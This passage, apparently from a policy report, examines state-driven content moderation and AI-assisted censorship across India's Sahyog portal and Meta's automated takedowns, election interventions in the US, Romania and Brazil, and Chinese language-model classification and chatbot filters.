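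Platforms face pressure to comply because they could lose their safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users post. Under Section 79(3)(b) of India's Information Technology Act, a platform loses that protection if it fails to act quickly after the government notifies it of unlawful content. Meta might then have to defend the tap-water post in court alongside its author. One post is worth almost nothing to Meta and a court case is expensive, so it has good reason to hide the post even if it thinks the post is lawful. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* reports that Delhi Police objected to two AI-generated videos, posted by the opposition Congress party, that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Meta said the videos did not break its own rules, but it restricted them because ignoring the notices could endanger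 its safe harbour.

Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to act on a notice, down from 36. A lawyer could hardly research a disputed claim about water quality in that time, let alone do so for thousands of notices a week.

Meta has reportedly dealt with the deadline by connecting its software to the portal. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, cites an Indian Express report that Meta can automatically remove content marked in Sahyog, with no separate human review. The government disputes part of this. It says that the connection dates from 2025, that Meta asked for it, and that reports of automated blocking were misleading (Mishra, 2026, *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*). The two accounts may describe different parts of the process, with the government's software only delivering notices and Meta's software acting on them. Meta says that in "limited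 countries" local law requires it to restrict content automatically and at scale, and a source at the company told The Hindu that India had become one of them.

In this example, the police would need one form to hide the tap-water post. Its author would then see a message saying that Meta had restricted the post under a legal requirement, sometimes with a mention of Meta's automated systems. According to Alt News, she would get no copy of the order and no case number, and would not learn which authority made the request, so she would not know whom to ask to restore the post. Meta says it usually tells users which authority made a request, but not in India and six other places, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. The Wire reports that even when Meta agrees that a removal was unlawful, it asks the government for an unblocking order before putting the post back.

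X handles these notices differently. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that X told one film critic, Prashanth Rangaswamy, that the electronics ministry had asked it to block his satirical post. According to X's figures, cited in South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026), the company complied with 26,641 of 29,118 government requests (91.5%) in the first half of 2025 and refused about one in twelve. This suggests how many requests a company might reject if its staff could still refuse them, though it doesn't show that the rejected requests were unlawful.

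### The Karnataka ruling

X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the portal unlawful. X accepted that the government could block content under another part of the Act, Section 69A, which requires written reasons and has procedural safeguards that the Supreme Court upheld in 2015. But it argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its protection, and does not give thousands of officers the power to order removals. DIGIPUB, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined the case in support of X and argued that the notices also violated the rights of the Indian authors whose work was removed.

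The government replied that officers followed a statutory procedure and acted only on unlawful content. According to SFLC.in, its examples of unlawful content included "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". The second description could easily cover a post about dirty tap water. The government also argued that India's internet had changed greatly since 2015, with nearly four times as many users.

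Justice M. Nagaprasanna ruled for the government on 24 September 2025. He held that the portal was a lawful administrative tool for fighting cybercrime and that the 2015 judgment, which concerned older rules, did not apply to the current ones. He also held that X, as an American company, could not claim the free-speech rights that India's constitution reserves for citizens.

SFLC.in objects that the court spent much of its judgment establishing that governments may regulate speech, which X had already conceded. The harder issue was whether officials could avoid the safeguards of Section 69A by using a different section. The point about citizenship also does little to answer DIGIPUB, whose members are Indian. SFLC.in has campaigned against the portal, but readers can check this criticism against the arguments the court recorded.

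X appealed. In March 2026 a two-judge bench of the same court asked the government to respond and set a further hearing for 11 June. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports about 2,300 removal orders through the portal between October 2024 and October 2025, and nearly 200,000 between March and July 2026.

### What explains 5.44 million restrictions?

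Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026. This was a 131-fold increase from the previous six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026), and a 194-fold increase from the first half of 2025.

| What was counted | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items Meta restricted in India under local law | January–June 2025 | 28,000 | Surya and Usmani |
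| The same | July–December 2025 | 41,400 | Surya and Usmani |
| The same | January–June 2026 | 5.44 million | Surya and Usmani |
| Government blocking orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | March–July 2026 | About 195,000 | Alt News |
| Web addresses the government sent to platforms for takedown | March–July 2026 | About 298,000 | Mishra |

Government notices alone cannot account for Meta's total. Even if the government had sent all 298,000 addresses to Meta before the end of June, they would equal only 5.5% of the 5.44 million items. The government's figures omit January and February, but it would have had to send an enormous number of notices in those two months to make up the difference.

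The most likely explanation is that Meta's software restricts content that no official has individually reported. Iyer reaches this conclusion, which fits Meta's statement about countries where it must restrict content automatically. Changes to automated blocking in one country can move Meta's worldwide total of local-law restrictions by tens of millions. Meta reported that the total fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the next six months, mainly because it made fewer automated geoblocks in Indonesia.

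One notice could also lead to many restrictions if software finds copies of the same video. Each of the 298,000 addresses would have to lead to about 18 restricted items on average to reach 5.44 million, which is possible for popular clips. Meta has not published the criteria its system uses in India. Alt News suggests that the system might look for keywords, particular images, or AI-generated content without the label that Indian rules require. If missing labels explain most of the total, millions of the restricted items may have nothing to do with politics.

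Nobody outside Meta can say what share of the notices was political. The government says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Removing such material quickly can protect victims, but the published breakdown supports the government's claim for only part of the notices. I4C, which focuses on these offences, sent about 51,000 of the 298,000 addresses, or 17%. State governments sent 244,000, or 82%, and the reported figures do not show what those concerned.

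Child abuse material also probably doesn't explain Meta's 5.44 million local-law restrictions. Such material breaks Meta's own rules, and Meta excludes content removed under those rules from this count. Meta acted on 5.3 million items of child sexual exploitation in India in the same six months, according to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026), but that figure probably counts different content.

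Surya and Usmani report that SFLC.in found most of the content taken down after the 2026 youth protests was political. The protests grew out of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement named after a remark by India's chief justice about unemployed young people. By mid-October, SFLC.in had documented more than 200 posts taken down in connection with the protests. One Instagram video, with over 11 million views, showed a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her.

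This evidence is strong for the individual posts but weak for the total. Digital rights groups may hear from people who lose a political post but will not hear from a fraudster who loses an advertisement. The list of cases that SFLC.in sent to Meta also begins on 20 July, after the period covered by the 5.44 million figure.

Both sides could be right about the notices they describe. Even if only 1% of the restrictions were political, that would be 54,400 items in six months, more than Meta restricted in India in the second half of 2025. A senior official told the Indian Express that officials issued a significant share of the orders, particularly those to Instagram, while protests were gaining momentum. The official's account is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's estimate because it came from inside the government.

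Political content was a large part of the total even before the surge. Meta's *India* reports that more than 22,000 of the 41,400 items it restricted in the second half of 2025 were AI-generated content about local politicians. Those restrictions were at least backed by court orders, which police had submitted. Some of the items may have been deceptive fakes and others obvious satire, but the figures do not separate them.

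### The Prime Minister's post

In July 2026 Meta restricted a video of Modi addressing students, then restored it within hours. Manifest Media's *Meta apologises over temporary restriction on PM Modi's post* (2026) reports that Meta's Joel Kaplan apologised to the IT minister and blamed an operational error. SFLC.in's *Representation regarding content moderation practices, account restrictions, and transparency* (2026) attributes the restriction to an automated system. Meta did not publicly explain the error, so the episode does not show that the Sahyog connection was responsible.

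The mistake showed how quickly Meta can correct a restriction when the author is powerful, but other people's posts continued to disappear. The Wire reported that, around the time of the apology, Meta had blocked posts by the Congress party's youth wing, a spokesman for the Cockroach Janta Party and two news organisations, The Hindu and Scroll. The Hindu's post was about a woman injured by pellets in Kashmir. Although such restrictions are defended partly as a way to counter misinformation, Alt News says that Instagram also restricted one of its fact-checks, apparently because it contained the word "Khalistani", which refers to supporters of a separate Sikh state.

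Meta also faced pressure unrelated to any single notice. Days before Kaplan's apology, police in Hyderabad had opened a case against the head of Meta's Indian business over AI-generated videos of Modi. Officials had reportedly questioned whether Meta could lose its safe harbour because of its recommendation software. In October, on the day of a large protest in Delhi, the electronics ministry asked Meta to check that its recommendations did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives". India therefore combines formal notices with jawboning. A company that fears for its staff as well as its safe harbour is likely to set its filters to remove more than the notices require.

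### Forged orders

Two sets of forged orders came to light in November 2026. In one, a forger used the name of a senior Delhi police officer to order X to block the accounts of SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, for allegedly defaming the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party emerged. According to Reuters' *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups’ accounts* (2026), the forger sent the notices through X's online form and cited the three-hour rule. X forwarded them to the two groups before discovering they were fake.

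The New Indian Express' *Imposter, not Delhi Police, sent request to block IFF, SFLC handles* (2026) reports that X took no action against either group's account and complained to the police. The forgeries still caused a public outcry and led the Internet Freedom Foundation to go to court over an order that no officer had issued. X had told the groups about the notices, so they could object, and the fraud came out within days. An Instagram user who sees only the words "legal request" would have no way to expose a forgery.

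The case is also an argument for a central portal. The forger used X's own form, and a portal that accepts notices only from verified officers should be harder to fool. But a forger who obtained an officer's login could do more damage if the portal were connected to software that acts without review.

Two forged court orders led India's Department of Telecommunications to block 129 betting sites, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders*. On 19 July, somebody emailed the department what looked like an order from the Rajasthan High Court, and two days later it told internet providers to block 34 sites. In September it had them block another 95 because of an order in the name of a judge in Allahabad. That document had a seal and a QR code, but the code led to a web page showing only the case number from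 the email. Neither order appears in the courts' online records.

Gambling is illegal in India, so the government might have been able to block the sites lawfully anyway. The forgeries are not known to have silenced any critic, but they led a ministry and the country's internet providers to enforce orders that no judge had made. Officials had discussed the complaints among themselves before passing them on, so automation was not to blame. The directions stood for months, until journalists asked the courts whether the orders existed.

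Reuters' *Modi's office probes website takedowns* (2026) reports that Modi's office asked the telecoms secretary for an explanation. The government is now considering a way to authenticate court orders and official notices, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans Court Order Verification Mechanism After 129 Betting Websites Were Blocked*. This would help platforms and ministries reject forgeries, but it would not help with the Goa complaint, which the police actually sent.

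## What have interventions in elections shown?

Elections leave little time to correct mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes the tap-water post in March, its author can appeal, and her neighbours may know by April that she was right. If the platform removes it three days before the council election and she wins her appeal a week later, voting will already be over. Action against a false post can also come too late. Wrongful removals and missed falsehoods both become more harmful as polling day approaches, so urgency alone is not a reason to remove more posts or fewer.

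The people who decide whether to intervene may also have a stake in the election. A minister who reports a rumour to a platform in the last week of a campaign may sincerely want to protect the public, but she also wants to stay in office.

### The Hunter Biden laptop story

On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the US presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had apparently left at a repair shop. Facebook demoted the story that day while it waited for fact-checkers to examine it. Twitter blocked links to it, even in private messages, and locked the newspaper's account. Twitter acted under its rule against hacked material and had not found the story to be false.

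Both companies had been expecting a leak. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, said in a sworn statement that federal agencies had warned in meetings of a probable "hack-and-leak" operation in October. He had also heard rumours in those meetings that it would involve Hunter Biden, though he later testified that he thought another technology company had raised the name. In his August 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that the FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company where Hunter Biden had been a director.

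The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019. Laura Dehmlow, an FBI official, told congressional investigators in 2023 that Twitter asked about it on the day the story appeared. One FBI employee began to confirm that the laptop was real, but a lawyer interrupted to say that the bureau had no further comment. Investigators have good reasons not to discuss open cases, but here the government had given the platforms a general reason for suspicion and then withheld confirmation that the laptop was real, which would have reduced that suspicion.

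Twitter changed its policy within two days, but the New York Post could not use its account until 30 October. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter, later called the block a "total mistake". Zuckerberg wrote that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He added that Facebook no longer demotes posts in the US while they await a fact-check. In 2022 experts working for the Washington Post authenticated almost 22,000 emails from a copy of the laptop's drive, but could not verify most of the data on it. Genuine emails do not prove everything the New York Post inferred from them about Joe Biden.

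Twitter's block may not have reduced the story's audience. Zignal Labs, the company whose software ICE later rented, found that shares of the article nearly doubled just after the block. Some Republicans believe Donald Trump lost the election because of the suppression, but nobody has produced good evidence of its effect on votes.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership in the summer of 2020 to find false claims about how to vote and whether the count was honest. They were the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington centre, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. DiResta, whose work on influence operations appears earlier, helped lead the partnership.

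Analysts opened a "ticket" for each claim, collected links to posts that repeated it, and looked for evidence from election officials or the press. If the posts seemed to break a platform's rules, analysts could send the platform the links. Election officials and civil society groups could submit tickets too. About 16% of the tickets came through the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that passed on reports from state and local election officials and received federal money for its election work.

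According to its 2021 final report, the partnership handled 639 tickets and sent platforms 4,832 links. The platforms acted on 35% of the links. They labelled 21% (about 1,000), removed 13% (about 630) and put 1% behind a warning.

Critics have often cited a much larger figure, accusing the partnership of getting 22 million tweets censored. The researchers replied that this was the number of tweets they counted after the election to measure how far the main false stories had spread. They had not reported those tweets to anyone.

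A better criticism is that the partnership was not independent of the government. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published an email in which a member of the Atlantic Council's lab wrote that the partnership had been set up at the request of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They also published tickets about jokes, opinions and accurate statements. In some of these tickets, the partnership recommended specific action to the platform. The Republicans argued that officials had used universities to do what the Constitution forbids the government from doing itself. Stanford replied that its researchers had conceived the project, that CISA neither funded nor directed it, and that the platforms made their own decisions. The Supreme Court left the matter open in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

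The committee also complained that the tickets affected mainly conservatives. The researchers answered that in 2020 most false claims of fraud came from Trump's side, so an even-handed search would still have produced a lopsided list. The failure of dozens of lawsuits over the result supports their factual claim, but it doesn't show that the search was fair, since a biased search could also have produced a lopsided list. Testing for bias would require taking a random sample of equally popular claims about the election from both sides and comparing the share of each side's false claims that the analysts had reported.

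### How Romania annulled a presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was polling below 1% at the start of November 2024. On 24 November he won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes from a security council meeting on 28 November. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the entire election on its own initiative (European Court of Human Rights, *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*). The runoff was two days away, and Romanians abroad were already voting (International IDEA, *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election*, 2024).

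*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. The court found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through opaque use of digital technology and AI, that material promoting him lacked the markings that electoral law requires, and that his declared campaign budget of zero contradicted the intelligence notes.

The strongest evidence is about money. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), TikTok confirmed that a Romanian citizen, Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 to users promoting Georgescu in the month before the vote. Prosecutors later charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare, a network of investigative journalists. The charges don't establish his guilt, but TikTok's records are evidence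 of the payments whether or not Russia was involved.

The notes also document organisers on the messaging service Telegram telling supporters which hashtags and emoji to use, and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. The intelligence service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote.

The notes give much weaker evidence on whether those accounts were fake. Of 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in every video, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and the Romanian Intelligence Service described the rest as belonging to real people who posted voluntarily. It found no shared IP addresses and treated this as part of a deliberate method, although thousands of genuine supporters would also have separate addresses. Its *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) relayed TikTok's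 view that the people posting were "basically coordinated volunteers". Software that looks for coordination would have found them but could not have determined whether their campaign was legitimate.

Romania's interior ministry found that someone had paid more than 100 influencers to describe an ideal president without naming one. Most did not know they were helping a particular candidate, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024). Comments under their videos then promoted a candidate. The ministry detected no artificial amplification on TikTok before 24 November. Views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November, too late to have influenced the vote.

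Brussels Signal (2026), a conservative news outlet, cites later reports that a rival Romanian party funded the supposed influence operation. Romanian journalists had traced payments for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which said it had paid for something else. If the journalists were right, part of what looked like a foreign operation began as a domestic party's advertising.

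For all the court's concern about AI, neither of the domestic intelligence notes describes any AI-generated material in Georgescu's campaign.

### What officials inferred about Russia

None of the published notes contains direct evidence that Russia ran the TikTok campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes Russia's motives and its methods in other countries, and judges Romania to be a target of "aggressive hybrid actions", but doesn't mention Georgescu. The domestic service recorded more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. It thought their scale and methods suggested that a state was responsible, but had no "clear data on the attacker or on the impact". The telecommunications service found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data.

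The inference was still reasonable as a suspicion. The interior ministry found that the influencers' script reused text from a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova, and TikTok had identified accounts tied to the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted Romanians. The Institute for the Study of War's *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania* (2024) concluded from the wider pattern that the Kremlin was probably involved. According to Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports*, the published foreign intelligence note is only an excerpt from a longer report, so the government may have had better evidence, but voters could not examine it when their votes were annulled.

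TikTok's statements seem to conflict. The company said it had neither seen nor received proof that 25,000 accounts were working together, according to a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee that is cited in bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. TikTok has also published a report about tens of thousands of accounts that promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Both statements could be accurate, because a network of fake accounts for hire need not be the network that the intelligence service described, and neither network would have to be Russian.

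### Did the evidence justify annulment?

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) states that a court need not prove that irregularities changed the result to annul an election, but that they must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about it. The court should hear the affected candidates, identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and never rely solely on classified intelligence. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, did not rule on the facts of the Romanian case. It wrote that breaches of campaign finance rules can justify annulment, but that it could hardly imagine the content of a candidate's messages doing so.

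The test is difficult to apply. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, roughly 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. The illegal promotion got him into the runoff only if it won him about one in six of his votes, or somewhat fewer if those voters would otherwise have backed a close rival. That is conceivable, since he rose from below 1% in under a month, but nobody has measured it. Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a tiny effect could have decided who faced Georgescu. The court published no estimate of either effect.

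The court's procedure was weaker than its concern about money. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), the court had confirmed the first round without asking for the intelligence, although the security council had already met. Four days later it relied on summaries of that intelligence. *Venice Commission*, an analysis by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, notes that nobody can appeal against the ruling in Romania. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint, but the European right to free elections has not so far covered presidential votes, so the rejection did not endorse the evidence.

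Several people had a stake in the outcome. Iohannis, who declassified the notes, stayed in office past the end of his term because of the ruling. Ciolacu, whom the first round had eliminated, called the annulment "the only correct solution". Neither fact proves a bad motive. Lasconi, who had reached the runoff, condemned the decision as illegal.

### What late detection cost

The authorities could have taken less drastic steps earlier. According to the intelligence service, TikTok had noticed a campaign to promote Georgescu in 2020 and judged it suspicious in 2021. *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (Lupu, 2026) reports that Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland all asked for meetings with platforms and the European Commission before their 2024 votes. Romania's meeting took place on 29 November, five days after the first round. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, replied that European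 law did not require it to ask for one.

Before the vote, on 20 November, the electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked the legally required code. TikTok received the order at 8 a.m. the next day and confirmed nearly 30 hours later that it had geoblocked the posts. Officials later found that such material remained visible in Romania on election day.

If officials had enforced the labelling and spending rules on every candidate from the start of the campaign, voters would have known that someone was paying for the videos. Nobody would have needed to prove a Russian connection or judge whether any claim was true. By 6 December, the choice was to accept a possibly unlawful result or discard more than nine million votes. The Venice Commission had warned that a rerun is never a true repetition because circumstances change. One change in Romania was that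 the authorities barred Georgescu, who had come first in the annulled vote, from standing in the new election in May 2025. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won it.

### The argument two years later

On 27 November 2026 President Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of opaque financing and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not because of Russian influence (Nitu 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). He clarified later that day that the ruling was not directly based on Russian interference, but that this did not rule out attempts at it (Popescu 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). His account matches the ruling, which names no foreign state. It also helps Dan, who owes his office to the rerun, because a ruling based on campaign finance can stand without proof of Russian involvement. But many people at home and abroad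 accepted the annulment as a defence against Russia, so the clarification weakens the public case for the annulment more than the legal one.

Dan was responding to a 436-page report from AUR. The party's leaders presented it as the work of a parliamentary committee, but only one AUR deputy, Laura Gherasim, signed it, according to Veridica's *AUR prezintă propriul raport despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. She concluded that the judges had abused their power and that only Romanian institutions had interfered. No proof about Russia has been published, which supports part of her criticism but does not show that Russia did nothing. Gherasim also claimed that TikTok's report on tens of thousands of accounts did not exist, but Veridica found it on TikTok's website. The presidency replied that AUR had offered no new legal arguments. However, AUR has a fair complaint about the official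 report that Dan promised. *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul* (Ionescu, 2026) records that he was still explaining in September why he had not published it.

The European Commission could have provided a more independent account. It opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over the manipulation of its recommendation system and its policies on political advertising (SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024)). The case was still open in January 2026, although TikTok had by then improved how it detected and labelled political accounts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the subject, urged the Commission to publish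 the results of its investigations into platforms (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026)). The Romanian court had reached its decision two days after the notes became public, but nearly two years later the Commission had still not published findings that might have tested the court's account of TikTok.

Parliament concluded that Europe needs stronger shared defences. Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 it adopted its committee's recommendations on the European Democracy Shield by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions. The Commission had proposed the Shield, a package of measures against foreign interference and manipulation, in November 2025. Its European Centre for Democratic Resilience began work in February 2026, pooling information from member states, developing early warnings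 and coordinating responses. This centralises analysis, but the centre has no power to remove posts. An earlier warning might have helped Romania, but the centre could also spread one agency's mistaken suspicion to 27 governments unless it shares the evidence with the warning.

### Brazil's electoral court

In Brazil, judges can order platforms to remove content during an election campaign. The Superior Electoral Court both runs elections and settles disputes about them. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, it gave itself the power to act faster against false or "seriously decontextualised" claims about the electoral process. Platforms had two hours to obey an order, or one hour around election day, and faced fines of at least 100,000 reais (about $19,000) for each hour of delay. Once the full court had ruled against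 a claim, its president, Alexandre de Moraes, could extend the order to identical content without a new case. He could also suspend a platform that repeatedly disobeyed.

The court had good reason to want posts removed quickly. Bolsonaro had spent years making unfounded claims that electronic voting machines were open to fraud, and an ordinary lawsuit would have been too slow to deal with a rumour that broke on the eve of the vote. In January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, which showed that the danger was real, but also that fast removals had not persuaded them to accept the result. The court ruled against both campaigns, ordering the removal of attacks on Lula and of posts that linked Bolsonaro to cannibalism.

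The Brazilian electoral court's use of its older powers shows how far judges may go under pressure. In the same week, it voted 4–3 to stop the company Brasil Paralelo from releasing a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the runoff. Cármen Lúcia, who voted with the majority, acknowledged the danger of censorship and stressed that the ban was temporary, but a film about a candidate loses much of its political value once the vote is over. A phrase like "seriously decontextualised" also allows a judge to remove an accurate statement because it leaves out context, as most campaign advertising does.

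Brazil went into the October 2026 election with wider rules than it had in 2022. In 2024 the electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns, required labels on other AI-generated material and made platforms liable if they failed to remove certain kinds of content immediately, such as serious falsehoods about the voting system. In 2025 the Supreme Court widened platforms' general liability for users' posts. These rules gave companies a reason to remove doubtful posts before any judge had seen them, as the threat of losing safe harbour does in India. A count of court orders would therefore understate the electoral court's influence in 2026, and a fair assessment also needs the platforms' records of what they removed without an order. The 2022 orders are still the firmer evidence, because appeals that expose a mistaken order can take months.

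### The three cases on one scale

| | United States: laptop story, 2020 | Romania: annulment, 2024 | Brazil: removal orders, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Executives at two companies | Constitutional judges | Electoral judges, sometimes one alone |
| Evidence | General warnings of a leak; none that this one was Russian | Payment records and intelligence summaries; no published proof of Russian control | The disputed post, often with a rival campaign's complaint |
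| Speed | The same day | Two days after declassification, 12 days after the vote | One or two hours for a platform to obey |
| Review | Public criticism; Twitter reversed itself within two days | No appeal in Romania | Appeals to the full court and, on constitutional questions, the Supreme Court |
| Cost if wrong | Voters have less access to a true story for days | More than nine million valid votes lost and the leading candidate displaced | Voters miss lawful speech until after the election |
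| Cost of inaction if the threat is real | A foreign leak spreads without warning | Hidden money helps to choose a president | False claims lead voters to reject a fair result |

Access to a formal court did not guarantee that mistakes were corrected better. No court oversaw Twitter's decision, but the company reversed it during the campaign because the block was public and the newspaper could complain loudly. An ordinary user whose post Facebook had quietly demoted would have had neither advantage. Brazil had the clearest route of appeal, but even a quick appeal can come too late when a platform must comply within an hour and the vote is the next morning.

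Romania's annulment of its election was the most severe action and came with the least opportunity for review. The judges could not reverse it after two days, as Twitter did with its block, so they needed much stronger evidence than a company needs to add a label. They had fairly strong evidence of hidden payments, weaker evidence that the payments had affected the result, and almost no public evidence of who was ultimately behind the campaign.

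## How well does AI censorship work where courts do not restrain it?

People in India and Brazil can ask a judge to review an order that removed their posts, though the ruling may come too late to matter. In China the courts do not overrule the Communist Party on what people may say online, and users have no formal way to appeal against a platform's decision (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, *The party's AI*, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025). China is therefore the best place to see what the technology can do when the law barely limits it. Success also means something different there, because the operators of a Chinese system may want it to remove true posts, which would count as a failure in Britain.

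### Rumours and dissent in the same law

A single article of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids using the internet to incite subversion of state power or to spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order. Platforms enforce both bans with the same staff and software.

They were doing so before the law existed. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, posts about iodised salt disappeared at a high rate from Weibo, China's main microblogging site, probably because officials wanted to stop false rumours about contaminated salt. After a high-speed train crash killed 40 people at Wenzhou that July, posts containing a term for asking someone to resign began to disappear too.

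A ban on rumours can also suppress a warning that is wrong in its details but right about the danger. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat that seven patients had SARS. Police reprimanded him for making untrue comments. The patients had COVID-19, a new disease caused by a close relative of the SARS virus. China's Supreme People's Court later wrote that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. Even a perfectly accurate fact-checker would have flagged Li's message, because the patients did not have SARS.

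China's safety standard for generative AI also lists both falsehood and dissent as risks. According to Ryan and colleagues, it sorts 31 categories of risk into five groups. One group covers false or misleading information, and the largest covers violations of "core socialist values", such as criticism of the party's leaders.

### The leaked dataset

In March 2025 researchers described how somebody in China had used a language model to sort this kind of material. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. According to Global Voices, the 300-gigabyte dataset contains 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts for classifying and ranking them with a model.

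China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analyses a small part of the data. Each article comes with the same prompt, which instructs the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. The categories range from sport and culture to politics, and the prompt gives the highest priority to military information, social developments and current political affairs. Articles in the social category included advice for families of people detained without charge by Shanghai police. China Media Project found that the model sorted articles by subject, regardless of accuracy, so a post about unsafe tap water would probably go in the social category whether or not it was true.

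*Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) lists political satire, including historical analogies and idioms, among the system's targets. For example, someone angry about the tap water might tell a story about an ancient magistrate who praised the town's well but drank only wine. A keyword filter would miss the criticism, but a language model might recognise it.

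Nobody has established who built the system. Baidu sells cloud services to other organisations, so the server's location does not identify the owner of the data. China Media Project could not tell whether a company had devised the categories or a regulator had imposed them. The prompt gives the purpose as "public opinion monitoring services", an industry that sells analysis to local governments and companies. The data is therefore good evidence that somebody had automated the reading of political content, but it does not show that anyone deleted a post as a result. It is also unclear how well the model performed. For example, articles about officials sentenced for corruption ended up in two different categories.

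China's monitoring industry grew out of scandals that were true, so a tool that looked only for falsehoods would not have helped officials contain them. China Media Project traces the industry to a 2007 scandal in Shanxi province, where parents looking for their missing children exposed brick kilns that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. Public anger spread faster than officials could contain it. By 2009 GoLaxy, a Beijing company, was selling a monitoring system to governments and businesses. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that GoLaxy's advertising used the example of the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder sold by Sanlu killed babies.

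### Filters on platforms and in chatbots

Chinese platforms are liable for what their users post, and the penalties can be severe. In 2016 an article calling on Xi Jinping to step down appeared on the news site Watching News. The authorities arrested the staff and suspended the company, according to Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025).

Smaller firms can buy censorship tools from larger ones. Ryan and colleagues describe a Baidu product that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, then blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for review. Tencent, which owns WeChat, sells a system that also gives users risk scores and can check group chats in workplace software. These descriptions rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the products do than of how accurately they do it.

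Private messages can disappear too. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message vanished from the sender's phone but stayed on his computer, and the colleague never received it. Law is an exiled Hong Kong activist and the account comes from one user, although a second user reported the same result.

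A chatbot needs a different kind of filter because the company's own model writes the forbidden text. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 queries five times. They found filters at three points: when the user submits a question, when the chatbot searches the web, and while it writes the answer.

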